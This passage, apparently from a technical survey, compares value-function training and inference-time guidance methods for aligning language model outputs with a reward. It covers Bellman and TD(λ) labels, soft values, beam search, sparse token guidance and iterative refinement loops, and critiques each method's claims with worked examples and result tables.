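CD-Q's advantage is that it can train on answers from any source. Suppose people wrote the training answers and chose the good ending d half the time after A. Regression on final scores would give A a value of 2. The Bellman label weights the two endings by the base model's probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, and gives the correct value of 0.4. The developer needs the base model's next-token probabilities throughout training, but does not have to sample answers from it.

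The disadvantage is that the labels are wrong wherever the network's predictions are wrong. The reward enters at the last token, and successive updates carry it back to earlier tokens along with any errors in later predictions. Mudgal and colleagues note that a modified version of the procedure provably converges. The label also averages over every token in the vocabulary, most of which rarely occur in the data. When Han and colleagues trained a network with one output per token, these labels did much worse than labels that used only the token in the data. They suspect that poor predictions for rare tokens caused this.

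Value augmented sampling combines the two approaches with TD(λ), a standard method in which λ runs from 0 to 1. If an answer has n tokens left after prefix s, and s₁, s₂ and so on are its next prefixes, the label for s is

(1 − λ) · [ V(s₁) + λ V(s₂) + … + λⁿ⁻² V(sₙ₋₁) ] + λⁿ⁻¹ · r(y).

The loss is again the squared difference between V(s) and the label. The label is the final score when λ = 1 and the network's prediction one token later when λ = 0. Han and colleagues used 0.95 on most tasks and 0.98 on one. At 0.95, the final score has a weight of 0.38 in the label when 20 tokens remain and 0.006 when 100 remain. At 0.98, its weight is 0.14 when 100 remain. So even with λ close to 1, labels at the start of a long answer consist mostly of the network's predictions.

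The evidence that these blends help is modest. Han and colleagues found that λ = 0 did slightly worse on one summarisation task, and that in dialogue their method traded off reward against KL divergence better than the same method with λ = 1. Liu's group used each value function to guide a summarisation search that keeps the partial answers with the highest values. Average reward was 4.05 with regression on final scores and 4.15 with TD(λ). Plain regression on four answers per prompt reached 4.25 before any second round, so extra samples helped here at least as much as the more elaborate labels. Carleton and colleagues avoid TD(λ) because bootstrapping can make training biased and unstable, and instead rely on their repeated endings to control the noise.

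### Learning the distribution of rewards

The soft value depends on how often each reward occurs, so the average reward is not enough to compute it. Zhou and colleagues therefore train the network to predict the probability of each reward when the base model finishes the answer. The network could instead be trained with exp(r/β) as the label, since the soft value can be computed from its average. But with a reward of 0 or 1 and β = 0.1, the labels would be 1 and about 22,000, and a few successes would dominate the loss.

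If the reward is 0 or 1, the network outputs a success probability p̂, and the loss is binary cross-entropy:

L = − r ln p̂ − (1 − r) ln(1 − p̂).

On average this is smallest when p̂ equals the true success rate. The soft value is then β ln( 1 + p̂ (exp(1/β) − 1) ). For other rewards, the developer divides the range into bins and the network outputs a probability for each. The loss is − ln ẑ(b), where ẑ(b) is the probability the network gave to the bin b that contains the actual reward. With rᵢ as the reward that bin i represents, the soft value is

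β ln Σᵢ ẑᵢ · exp( rᵢ/β ).

For 0/1 rewards, squared error also has its minimum at the success rate, so the two losses would give the same predictions with unlimited data and a flexible enough network. They differ in how heavily they penalise each mistake. If the network predicts 5% where the true rate is 1%, and 54% where the true rate is 50%, squared error penalises both mistakes equally, while cross-entropy penalises the first nearly eight times as heavily as the second. This suits the soft value, because with β = 0.1 the first mistake multiplies a token's odds by about 5 and the second by only 1.08. In Zhou and colleagues' ablation, switching from squared error to cross-entropy raised accuracy from 81.4% to 82.3% on GSM8K and from 65.4% to 67.4% on MATH.

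The binned version is sensitive to small prediction errors when rewards vary widely. Suppose β is 1 and the base model always earns 0 after some prefix, but the network gives a probability of 0.001 to a bin with a reward of 8. The soft value should be 0, yet the formula gives 1.38. Carleton and colleagues point out that a reward with no fixed range also worsens the shortage of high rewards in the base model's samples.

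Zhou and colleagues prove that their method converges to the RLHF optimum if the network can represent the true reward distribution. Their error bound grows with a factor that compares the highest possible reward with the soft value of a prefix. For 0/1 rewards, this factor is about 1/p, where p is the base model's success rate from the prefix, as long as p is not too small. At a 1% success rate and β = 0.1, the factor is about 100, so the bound is still much looser when good examples are scarce.

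### Which policy value augmented sampling describes

Han and colleagues make a stronger claim for average values. They state that reweighting the frozen model with its own value function solves the usual constrained problem of maximizing expected reward within a given KL divergence from the base model. If that were true, samples from the frozen model and one round of training would be enough to find the optimal policy.

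Their definition of the value contradicts this. Like controlled decoding, value augmented sampling uses the expected reward when the frozen base model generates all the remaining tokens, so it misses the RLHF optimum in the same way, both in the tree and in Zhou and colleagues' example. The proof correctly starts from the identity behind TRPO. It then varies the probabilities at one step and sets the derivative to zero, ignoring how this changes which prefixes come later and the reward and divergence the policy receives there. The result is the best choice of one token when the base model generates the rest.

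The claim does hold approximately when the guidance is weak. For large β, the soft value is close to the average reward plus σ²/(2β), so the difference shrinks as β grows. After A in the tree, with β = 10, the average is 0.40 and the soft value is 0.48. This fits Han and colleagues' premise that the base model needs only a small change. But in the experiments where GPT-4 was to judge the answers, they chose the guidance strength that gave the highest reward, which is not necessarily small.

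Average values also have a practical advantage. The average of a sum of rewards is the sum of their averages, so a developer can train one value function for each reward and combine them during generation. Han and colleagues did this for a summary's faithfulness to the source, coverage of the main ideas and conciseness. Soft values do not add up this way, because the exponential of a sum depends on which high rewards occur together.

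### Why a reward model is a poor substitute

ARGS, which Khanov and colleagues published in 2024, skips value training and applies the reward model to each unfinished answer. The reward model learned from pairs of finished answers with the Bradley–Terry loss,

L = − ln σ( r(winner) − r(loser) ),

where the logistic function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning. This loss constrains the scores of finished answers only. Two reward models can agree on every finished answer and disagree on every prefix, and the training data give no reason to prefer either. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, cite an earlier proof by Rashid and others that the resulting prefix scores can be arbitrary.

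In the comparison by Liu's group, ARGS raised summary scores less than the trained value functions did. The base model scored 3.2, ARGS 3.55 and the value functions between 4.05 and 4.3. The reward model and the value function both started from the same 1-billion-parameter model, so size does not explain the difference.

An obvious fix is to train the reward model on prefixes too. PARGS cuts both answers in a pair to the same length and assumes that the winner's prefix is better than the loser's. Rashid and colleagues show how this can fail. Suppose that in a data set the best answer beats a middling one, which beats two poor ones. The best answer and the two poor ones share an opening, while the middling answer starts differently. The shared opening wins only one comparison out of three, so training puts its score ln 2, or 0.69, below the other opening's, even though it leads to the best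 answer. Prefix scores of this kind depend on how often each continuation appears in the data.

Rashid and colleagues also criticise values defined by the base model. In their example, one prefix leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so controlled decoding prefers the second prefix although the best answer starts with the first. They argue that it makes no sense to improve a model with a value function that depends on that model, and propose a target that depends only on the reward:

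L = ½ ( V(s) − maxₐ V(s + a) )².

They alternate this loss with the Bradley–Terry loss on finished answers. Its solution gives each prefix the reward of its best possible completion.

The example is correct, but the general argument would also count against policy iteration in general, which improves a policy using values that depend on that policy. The policy improvement theorem explains why this works. The example shows a weakness of stopping after one round. With β = 1, the first round makes the guided policy choose the ending worth 6 almost every time. In the second round, the two prefixes are worth about 6 and 4, so they are ranked correctly. The soft value ranks them correctly in the first round for any β below about 3.

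The maximum gives full credit to a completion that the base model would almost never write, and it tends to select values that the network overestimates. If the predictions for 30,000 possible tokens had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the largest overestimate would be about 4.

The losses also place different demands on the training data:

| Label for a prefix | What the network learns | Who can write the answers |
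|---|---|---|
| Final score | Average reward under the writer's policy | The policy whose values are wanted |
| Network's values, averaged over the base model's next tokens | Average reward under the base model | Anyone |
| TD(λ) blend of final score and later predictions | Average reward under the writer's policy | The policy whose values are wanted |
| Reward bin of the final score | Reward distribution, and from it the soft value | Anyone up to the prefix, then the base model |
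| Highest of the network's values for the next tokens | Reward of the best completion | Anyone |

### Network size, samples and tokenisers

A larger value function often gives better guidance. When Zhou and colleagues guided the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on MATH, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 63.1% with a 1-billion-parameter value function and to 64.1% with a 3-billion-parameter one. The older Llama 3 improved from 45.6% to 46.4% with the smaller value function and to 46.7% with the larger. Han and colleagues also found that performance fell as the value function shrank, but when their 1-billion-parameter value function guided a 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 still preferred the guided answers 68% of the time.

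Zhou and colleagues also compared a network that returns V for one candidate at a time with a network that returns Q for every token at once. Guidance with V was about one percentage point more accurate on both mathematics tests. They think the reason is that the V network has fewer parameters to learn and does more computation for each token.

Sampling more answers per prompt helps up to a point. Liu's group varied the number from one to five in a dialogue experiment with only one round. The average reward rose up to four answers, and a fifth added little. More answers also mean more training data, so the experiment can't show whether four answers to one prompt help more than one answer to each of four prompts. The total amount of data does matter. When Han and colleagues increased their data set from 32,000 to 96,000 examples, prediction error fell and the guided model's reward rose from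 0.287 to 0.411.

The base model and the value function may split text into tokens differently. This is not a problem when both come from a family with one vocabulary, such as the Llama 3 models that Zhou's and Liu's groups used. Han and colleagues paired a Pythia value function with Llama 2 and with GPT-3.5, whose vocabularies differ from Pythia's. A value function that reads text and returns one number can be used this way if the program converts each candidate prefix to text and tokenizes it again with the value function's vocabulary. A value function with one output per base-model token must share the base model's vocabulary.

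Splitting the text again with the value function's own tokeniser introduces a subtler mismatch. A base-model token may end in the middle of a word, where that tokeniser would not have cut, so the network receives a prefix unlike those in its training data. A developer can avoid this by cutting the training prefixes where the base model's tokens end, but the network then has to process many of these prefixes separately, which loses the saving from processing each answer once.

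A value function can also guide a base model other than the one whose answers it was trained on. Liu's group trained one on answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and used it to guide models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Their average rewards rose by about 11.5 and 12.8 points, respectively, compared with 11.8 for the 3-billion-parameter model. The values describe how the 3-billion-parameter model would finish an answer, but they transfer to another model if mostly the same openings lead to better answers from both, even if the models' average rewards differ.

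### Checking predictions on held-out prefixes

Final scores are poor labels for testing, because even a perfect value function has an expected squared error equal to their variance. Han and colleagues built a less noisy test set by generating half-finished answers, sampling ten completions of each and using the average reward as the label. For each task, they trained several networks with different learning rates and kept the one with the lowest squared error on this set. Averaging ten completions reduces the label's variance to a tenth, so after A in the tree it would fall from 1.44 to 0.144. The expected squared error measured there can't be lower than this remaining variance.

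In the data-size experiment, the error on these labels and the reward of the guided model moved in opposite directions:

| Training examples | Squared error on held-out prefixes | Reward of the guided model |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.852 | 0.287 |
| 64,000 | 0.811 | 0.355 |
| 96,000 | 0.676 | 0.411 |

The relationship is encouraging but rests on three networks, and overall squared error is not quite the right measure for guidance, which depends on differences between continuations of the same prefix. Because some prompts are easier than others, a network that learned only each prompt's average reward could have a fairly low error, yet it would give every candidate token the same value and leave the base model's probabilities unchanged. A more direct test is to extend a held-out prefix with each of several likely tokens, sample completions from each extension, and check whether the predictions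 rank the extensions in the same order as their average rewards. The completions should come from the policy the values are meant to describe, and the prefixes from the guided policy, because its text can differ from the training data.

If the network predicts soft values, the developer also needs to check that its predicted probabilities are accurate. For example, among prefixes with a predicted success rate of 2%, about 2% of the base model's completions should succeed. Small errors in probability have large effects on the guidance at low success rates, so this range needs the most test samples.

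The value function's predictions are easy to test on finished answers, the longest possible prefixes, because the reward is known. Zhou and colleagues had the base model write eight solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest predicted value. Accuracy rose from 69.1% for a single solution to 85.9% on GSM8K with Llama 3, and from 43.9% to 54.0% on MATH with Llama 3.1. The network could therefore tell many correct finished solutions from incorrect ones. Predictions near the start of an answer are harder and need a separate test, because most of the text that determines the reward has not been written yet.

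## Reweighting the model's choices during generation

To apply the reweighting formula exactly, a program would have to score every token in the vocabulary as a possible continuation at each step. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4's vocabulary has 100,256 tokens. With that vocabulary, a 53-token summary, the longest they allow in the Reddit experiment, would take about 5.3 million evaluations. Practical methods therefore score a small set of candidates. They differ in whether a candidate is a token or a chunk, and in whether the program draws a candidate at random or keeps the highest-valued one. These choices affect the distribution the answers come from, which often differs from the one in the formula.

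### Scoring only the likeliest tokens

Scoring only the k tokens with the highest base-model probabilities departs least from the formula. Liu and colleagues use k = 20 and multiply the probability of each of these tokens by exp(V(s + a)/β). They multiply the probability of every other token by exp(V(s)/β), where V(s) is the value of the current prefix. V(s) is a reasonable substitute for V(s + a) because it is the average of V(s + a) over all next tokens under the policy that the value function describes.

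Suppose the base model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.3, and thousands of other tokens share the remaining 0.1. The values are 1 after A, 2 after B and 1 after any other token, so V(s) is 1.3. With β = 1 and k = 2, the results are:

| Method | A | B | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Score every token | 0.396 | 0.538 | 0.066 |
| Score A and B, give the rest the prefix's value | 0.387 | 0.526 | 0.087 |
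| Score A and B, drop the rest | 0.424 | 0.576 | 0 |

The unscored tokens need a multiplier too. Adding a constant to every reward should not change the policy, but without that multiplier it would. If every reward in the example were 10 points lower, the multipliers for A and B would be close to zero, and the unscored tokens would end up with 99.8% of the probability.

Both shortcuts still sample from a reweighted policy, one with a coarser value function and the other with a smaller vocabulary. Neither can single out a good token outside the scored set. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. They note that staying among the base model's likely tokens keeps the text coherent but rules out high-reward answers that the base model would rarely write.

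### Drawing from scored chunks

Two prefixes that differ by one token are hard to tell apart, so some programs compare chunks. The base model writes several continuations of the same prefix, each perhaps 16 tokens long. The value function scores the prefix with each continuation added, and the program samples a continuation with probability proportional to exp(V/β).

This rule deliberately leaves out the base model's probability. A chunk that the base model generates often will also appear often among the candidates, so multiplying by its probability would count it twice. Zhang and colleagues leave it out of their candidate scores for this reason.

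With few candidates, the probabilities of choosing each chunk stay closer to the base model's than the formula requires. In the earlier two-option example, with chunks in place of tokens, A has a probability of 0.80 and a value of 1, B has a probability of 0.20 and a value of 2, and β is 1. The formula gives B a probability of 0.40, but a program can't choose B if the base model hasn't proposed it. Mudgal and colleagues instead use blockwise best-of-K, which keeps the proposed chunk with the highest value.

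| Chunks proposed | Probability of B, drawing by exp(V/β) | Probability of B, keeping the highest value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| No limit | 0.40 | 1 |

As the number of proposals grows, the random draw's probability of choosing B approaches the formula's, while the probability under the rule that keeps the highest value approaches 1. If B's value were 1.01 instead of 2, the random draw would choose B only slightly more than 20% of the time, but the last column would not change. Keeping the highest value depends only on the order of the values, so a tiny error that reverses two nearly equal chunks affects the choice as much as a large real difference.

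*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) treats both kinds of rule as solutions to one problem, which trades expected score against a regularisation term. Here β is the weight on that term, and always taking the highest value corresponds to β = 0. Choosing the best of fewer candidates has a similar effect to using a larger β. In the example, the best of four gives the same result as reweighting with β = 0.57, and the best of 16 the same as β = 0.20. With more than two options, usually no single β fits exactly. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) cites several analyses of how closely best-of-N, which chooses among whole answers, approximates the RLHF optimum.

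### Beam search over chunks

A program that keeps one chunk at a time can't go back if the chunk turns out badly. Beam search reduces this risk by carrying several partial answers, called beams, at once. The search in Iterative Reweight-then-Optimize has K beams and extends each in B ways. With K = B = 4 and 16-token chunks, it runs as follows:

1. The base model writes 16 openings, each 16 tokens long.
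2. Every value function trained so far scores each opening. The program divides each score by the β of its round and adds the results.
3. The program keeps the four openings with the highest totals.
4. The base model extends each of the four in four ways, which gives 16 partial answers of 32 tokens.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until all the answers are complete. The reward model then scores them, and the program returns the one with the highest score.

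For a summary of 53 tokens, the value functions rank the candidates after 16, 32 and 48 tokens, and the reward model makes the last choice.

β has a much smaller role here than in the formula. With one value function it has no effect, because dividing every score by the same number leaves the order unchanged. With several value functions, only the ratios between the βs matter. In the instruction-following experiment, Zhang and colleagues set β to 1, 2 and 2.5 for the three rounds, so the value functions have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.4. Doubling all three βs would produce the same answers.

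The number of proposals limits the distance from the base model instead. Best-of-16 can make an answer at most 16 times as likely as it was, because it samples only 16 answers from the base model. This caps the KL divergence at ln 16, or 2.8 nats. The beam search samples 16 first chunks, then four next chunks for each partial answer it keeps, so an answer of n chunks can become at most 4ⁿ⁺¹ times as likely. The cap is 5 · ln 4, or 6.9 nats, for a summary of four chunks. For an answer of 20 chunks it is 29 nats, which hardly restricts the search. These caps measure distance from the base model at the sampling settings used for the proposals.

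So this search looks for one high-scoring answer rather than sampling from the reweighted policy, and the base model's probabilities affect the result only through the chunks it proposes. Zhang and colleagues' convergence theorem applies to the exact formula, and they acknowledge that reweighting a sampled subset adds error. From the second round on, the training answers come from this search, including the reward model's final choice, so the new value function predicts how well the search will finish an answer, not how well the reweighted policy would.

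Liu and colleagues use a similar beam search and say that it ignores the KL constraint. They choose the final answer by its value, so they don't need the reward model during generation. They measure reward against KL divergence for top-k sampling, but compare only rewards for beam search. The higher rewards they report for beam search therefore don't show a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

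A particle filter also keeps several partial answers, but it aims at a known distribution. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) groups particle filters with best-of-N as methods that need only samples from the base model. After each chunk, the program redraws its set of partial answers, choosing each with probability proportional to exp((change in value)/β). By the end of an answer, the changes add up to the reward r minus the value of the prompt, so each answer's total weight is proportional to exp(r/β). With enough partial answers, the output approaches the RLHF optimum even if the value function is inaccurate, though a poor value function requires many more of them.

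### Preferring distinct candidates

The base model often generates the same chunk more than once. If a chunk has a probability of 0.5 after some prefix, there is a 69% chance that four extensions of that prefix include it at least twice. Identical texts have identical scores, so two or more of the four beams can end up holding the same text.

Zhang and colleagues therefore group identical candidates and fill the beams with the best candidate from each group before accepting any second copy. A distinct candidate can thus replace a higher-scoring copy. This would distort a random draw, where the number of copies reflects the base model's probabilities, but beam search doesn't preserve those probabilities anyway.

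The experiment compared four selection rules on 200 instructions from AlpacaEval 2.0, a public test set. A reward model compared each guided answer with the best-of-16 answer to the same instruction. The score is the percentage of instructions on which the reward model preferred the guided answer, with ties counted as half.

| How the program selects chunks | Score against best-of-16 |
|---|---|
| Beam search, copies allowed | 56.0% |
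| Beam search, distinct candidates first | 64.0% |
| Random draw by value, temperature 0.7 | 54.5% |
| Random draw by value, temperature 0.5 | 63.0% |

The temperature replaces β in the random draws. With 200 instructions, each percentage has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the 8-point gain from distinct candidates is encouraging but not certain, and the gap between 64.0% and 63.0% is well within the error. Search does not clearly beat sampling in this experiment. It does have the practical advantage of not needing a temperature, which matters because lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.5 changed the sampling result as much as requiring distinct candidates changed the search result.

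### Chunk length and the amount of training data

Zhang and colleagues also varied the chunk length from 4 to 512 tokens, using only the first round's value function. The win rate against best-of-16 rose and then fell.

With four-token chunks, the candidates have barely begun to differ, so the real differences in value are small compared with the prediction errors. Longer chunks give the value function more text to judge but leave fewer points at which the program can drop a poor candidate and continue a better one. When a chunk is as long as the whole answer, the value function has no partial answers to rank. The base model writes 16 complete answers and the reward model picks one, which is best-of-16, so the win rate returns to 50%.

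The best length depends on how accurate the value function is, and therefore on how much data it was trained on. The next table gives the length-controlled win rate against best-of-16. GPT-4 compares the answers, and a statistical correction removes its preference for longer ones.

| Training examples | 16-token chunks | 32-token chunks | 64-token chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 48.6% | 48.5% | 53.6% |
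| 2,048 | 51.3% | 50.9% | 54.6% |
| 4,096 | 56.5% | 49.0% | 53.5% |
| 8,192 | 59.9% | 58.0% | 56.2% |

With 1,024 examples, guidance every 16 tokens did no better than best-of-16, but guidance every 64 tokens did slightly better. A rough value function can still rank long chunks because they differ more from one another. With 8,192 examples, the shorter chunks did better, since using an accurate value function more often improves the results. Zhang and colleagues conclude that both 32-token and 64-token chunks help when data are scarce, but the table supports this only for 64 tokens. The low figure for 32-token chunks at 4,096 examples also suggests that differences of a few points are noise.

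### Guiding only some of the tokens

Token-by-token guidance can also skip some tokens. Liu and colleagues apply their top-k rule at every second or every fourth token and let the base model choose the rest. Guiding every second token gave the highest rewards over much of the KL range they tested, and guiding every fourth was about as good as guiding every token. Guiding every token took 2.7 times as long as guiding every fourth for summaries and 4.4 times as long for dialogue.

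A fixed schedule doesn't take the tokens into account. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) guides only the tokens at which the base model is uncertain. It measures uncertainty by entropy, the sum of −p ln p over all possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and 1.1 nats for an even choice among three. When entropy is above a threshold, the program reweights the 10 most likely tokens. Otherwise, it samples from the base model without calling the value function. The best threshold was usually around 1.0.

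Hu and colleagues tried other ways of choosing which tokens to guide, on 100 prompts from each of two tests. Choosing at random did worse than choosing by entropy, so guiding fewer tokens is not enough by itself. Guiding only the first tokens of an answer worked fairly well for harmful requests, where the opening tends to settle whether the model refuses, but less well for general instructions. Choosing by how far back the model's attention reaches gave less consistent gains.

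With the entropy rule, nearly all the models did best when the program guided between 20% and 80% of the tokens. In most settings, guiding about 20% was enough to match best-of-8. The value function chose among the eight answers, which makes this a weaker baseline than choosing with the reward model. The next table compares sparse guidance with guidance at every token, as judged by a reward model not used in training and by GPT-4o, which scores answers from 1 to 10.

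| Base model and test | Reward model, every token | Reward model, sparse | GPT-4o, every token | GPT-4o, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests | 12.86 | 12.66 | 8.11 | 8.17 |
| Qwen3-4B, harmful requests | 15.95 | 15.45 | 9.56 | 9.34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful requests | 1.34 | 0.95 | 5.49 | 5.33 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, general instructions | 4.16 | 6.20 | 6.89 | 6.97 |
| Qwen3-4B, general instructions | 9.70 | 11.07 | 7.18 | 7.69 |
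| Llama-3.2-3B, general instructions | 1.54 | 1.37 | 6.09 | 6.25 |

Sparse guidance beats guidance at every token in five of the six comparisons on general instructions, but guidance at every token is slightly ahead in five of the six on harmful requests. The results support the claim that most of the benefit comes from guiding a minority of tokens. Only the results on general instructions support the stronger claim that guiding the other tokens makes responses worse.

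Reweighting could do harm partly because the value function can be wrong. Suppose the base model gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%. With β = 1, a real advantage of 1 point raises the second token's probability to only 2.7%, so skipping reweighting at this position loses little. A false advantage of 5 points would raise it to 60%. Errors of that size are plausible because average scores in these experiments ranged from about −23 to 18.

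Skipping tokens can help even when the values are exact. In the earlier tree, where only A can lead to the rare reward of 4, guiding both tokens in round one gives an average reward of 1.86. Guiding only the second gives 2.2, because base-model values undervalue A. But the entropy rule could easily select the wrong token here. The first choice has an entropy of 0.69 nats and the second 0.33, so a threshold between the two would guide only the first token and give 0.79, barely more than the base model's 0.70. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens have large effects on what follows.

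Hu and colleagues' value functions also differ from those described so far. Their loss compares the final score with the average prediction over the whole answer, rather than with each prefix's prediction. The last prediction, which takes in the complete text, can make up any difference, so the loss does not determine the earlier predictions, and they may not equal expected rewards. When applied at every token, these value functions still guided generation better than those trained with the usual loss. For Qwen3-1.7B, the new loss raised the average score from 12.99 to 16.25 on harmful requests and from 3.13 to 5.53 on general instructions. It is therefore unclear how far the results for sparse guidance would apply to ordinary value functions.

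### What access each method needs

Token-by-token guidance requires the base model's probabilities for at least the k most likely tokens at every step, and the program must be able to choose the next token itself. Calculating the exact entropy for the entropy rule requires the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary.

Sampling or searching over chunks doesn't require access to the base model's probabilities. The base model only has to continue a given prefix for a set number of tokens, and the value function can run on another computer. Zhang and colleagues present this as a way for customers of a company such as OpenAI to improve a model through its API, the interface through which programs send it text, but their experiments used models with public weights. With a private model, the method works only if the API accepts a partial answer and continues it from exactly where it stops.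 If the API returns only complete replies to a prompt, a developer can still use best-of-N.

Chunks also make it easier to combine models with different vocabularies, because the tokenisers can then mismatch only at the end of each chunk, not at every token.

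## Running the second and later rounds

After one round, a developer has a guided policy and a value function that describes the base model. The second round begins with new answers from the guided policy. Zhang et al., Liu et al. and Carleton et al. all train a new value function on such answers, but they differ over which model it should reweight and whether the old value function stays in use.

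### The loop that keeps every value function

Iterative Reweight-then-Optimize, the method of Zhang and colleagues, starts with a pool of prompts, a base model π₀ and a reward model. Round t has five steps:

1. The program draws m prompts from the pool.
2. The current policy πₜ₋₁ answers them. In round one this is the base model alone, and later it is the base model guided by every value function so far.
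3. The reward model scores the finished answers.
4. The developer trains a new value function, Vₜ₋₁, to predict those scores from every prefix.
5. The program adds Vₜ₋₁ to the stored value functions, which gives the next policy:

πₜ(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · exp( V₀(s + a)/β₁ + V₁(s + a)/β₂ + … + Vₜ₋₁(s + a)/βₜ ).

This is the accumulating rule written out in full, with a separate β for each round. In the experiments, a beam search over chunks replaces the formula, both in step 2 and when the finished system answers users.

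The first value function starts from the weights of the reward model, and each later one starts from a copy of its predecessor. Training V₁ therefore leaves V₀ unchanged, which is necessary because the formula still uses V₀. Zhang and colleagues train each value function for ten passes over its data.

The published pseudocode leaves out a final training step, which developers have to add. Its last pass collects answers from the newest policy, but the policy it returns needs a value function trained on those answers.

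### Why each round needs new answers

The second value function should be trained on guided answers, even though they take longer to generate than the base model's. Training it on the first batch of base-model answers would only reproduce the first value function. In the earlier tree, where only A can lead to the rare reward of 4, adding this copy with β = 1 would lower the probability of A from 0.354 to 0.23 and the average reward from 1.86 to 1.69.

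Reusing the round-one values in round two is the same as running round one with half the β, so it amplifies any errors from round one. The policy improvement theorem applies only when the values describe the policy that the developer is improving. Training new values on the round-one policy's answers instead raises the average reward to 3.58.

### Two versions of Iterative Value Refinement

Liu and colleagues use a similar loop, but with the same set of prompts in every round. They initialise the value network once, before the loop, so later rounds continue training it.

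The paper describes the next step in two ways. In its equation for the guided policy, the value function reweights the fixed base model. This is the replacing rule with plain values, since the scores include no KL penalty. But in its algorithm, each round ends by overwriting the base policy with the guided policy. Taken literally, the next value function then reweights a policy that the previous value function has already reweighted, which is the accumulating rule.

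These are different systems. After two rounds, the replacing rule runs one value network and the accumulating rule runs two.

Most of the paper fits the replacing rule better. The algorithm returns a single value function and never saves an earlier copy. The formula for token-by-token sampling, which Liu and colleagues use to measure reward against KL divergence, also contains only one value function. On this reading, the overwriting step only changes which policy generates the next batch. But a developer who implemented the algorithm line by line would get the accumulating rule.

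Liu and colleagues sample the second batch with β = 2, which is β = 0.5 in the notation used here because they multiply values by β. This setting can't be compared directly with Zhang and colleagues' β = 1, because the two groups' reward models have different scales. To save time, Liu and colleagues apply the value function at every second token for summaries and every fourth for dialogue and instructions.

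Many of their test results come from a beam search instead of sampling. In those tests, the second value function predicts how well guided sampling would finish an answer, but the search finishes it. Zhang and colleagues avoid this mismatch by using the same search for training and testing.

### One value function for each objective

Carleton and colleagues designed MAVIS for users who want different balances between qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. They train one value function per objective, and the user chooses weights λ that add up to 1. For two objectives, the guided policy is

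π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · exp( [ λ₁ · V_help(s + a) + λ₂ · V_harm(s + a) ] / β ).

Each value function goes through its own rounds. In round one, the base model writes the answers, and the developer can use one batch for every objective by scoring it with different reward models. Carleton and colleagues recommend making this batch large, since unguided answers are the fastest to generate. In later rounds, the base model writes a new batch guided by the value function for one objective, and training continues from that function's existing weights. Under the replacing rule, the updated value function then reweights the original base model, and the old version is no longer used.

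To learn KL-regularised values, the developer subtracts a penalty from each answer's reward before training:

label = r(y) − ζ · ln( πₜ(y) / π₀(y) ), averaged over the sampled endings of the prefix.

The penalty weight ζ is optional and separate from β. Setting ζ = 0 gives the replacing rule with plain values. The paper's improvement theorem requires the penalty and the reweighting to have the same weight. In practice, Carleton and colleagues suggest strengthening the guidance until rewards are high enough, then looking for a ζ that keeps the divergence within the desired limit.

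When ζ is not zero, the label in the pseudocode does not match the theorem. The theorem defines the value of a prefix by subtracting only the divergence still to come, but the pseudocode uses the log ratio for the whole answer, including the tokens already in the prefix. Most of this excess cancels when the program compares candidate tokens, because they share the same earlier text, but the log ratio of the candidate token itself does not.

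In the tree, with β and ζ both equal to 1, this can undo all the guidance. Suppose the policy has reached the RLHF optimum. Its three possible answers have rewards of 4, 0 and 1, and log ratios of 2.49, −1.51 and −0.51. Subtracting each log ratio from its reward gives 1.51 for all three. A value function trained on these labels would return 1.51 for every prefix, and the next guided policy would be the base model again. If the sum starts after the prefix instead, the labels average 1.85 after A and 1 after B, and the policy stays at the optimum. A smaller ζ would undo only part of the guidance, so tuning β and ζ by hand could hide the problem.

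Combining objectives introduces another approximation. For whole answers, the optimal policy for a weighted sum of rewards is exactly the weighted product of the optimal policies for each reward. Carleton and colleagues apply the same combination to single tokens, where it is not exact. Suppose one opening has two equally likely endings. The first scores 4 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and the second scores 0 and 4. With β = 1, the soft value of the opening is 3.33 for each objective, because a policy optimized for one objective can favor the ending that scores well on it. With equal weights the combined value is also 3.33, but each ending averages only 2 across the two objectives. The program would rank this opening above one that always scores 3 on both.

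The three loops compare as follows.

| | Iterative Reweight-then-Optimize | Iterative Value Refinement | MAVIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the guided policy writes training answers | Beam search over chunks | Sampling, guided at every second or fourth token | Sampling, with several endings for each opening |
| Label for a prefix | Final reward | Final reward | Average final reward, minus an optional KL penalty |
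| Starting weights in round two | Copy of the first value function | The first value function | The first value function |
| Model that the new value function reweights | Previous guided policy | Base model in the equation, previous guided policy in the algorithm | Base model |
| Value networks in use after t rounds | t | 1 or t | 1 per objective |
| Rounds in the main experiments | 3 | 2 | 1 to 4 |

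### Distance from the base model and memory

Carleton and colleagues criticise the accumulating method because it doesn't explicitly limit the KL divergence from the base model and needs several value functions for a single objective. They direct these criticisms at the workshop paper on Successive Policy Iterations, but both also apply to Iterative Reweight-then-Optimize.

A simple bound shows how much the missing KL limit matters. Suppose the highest and lowest values differ by R. Under the replacing rule, reweighting can multiply a token's probability by at most exp(R/β), however many rounds there are. Under the accumulating rule, the limit after t rounds is

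exp( R · (1/β₁ + 1/β₂ + … + 1/βₜ) ).

With β fixed at 1, the sum in brackets is 3 after three rounds. With β set to 1, 2 and 2.5 in successive rounds, it is 1.9. If β grows as the square root of the round number, the sum still reaches 18.6 after 100 rounds. The criticism is therefore correct for the formula, but a developer who stops after three rounds limits the sum in practice. The replacing rule's bound applies to each token, so a long answer can still end up far from the base model.

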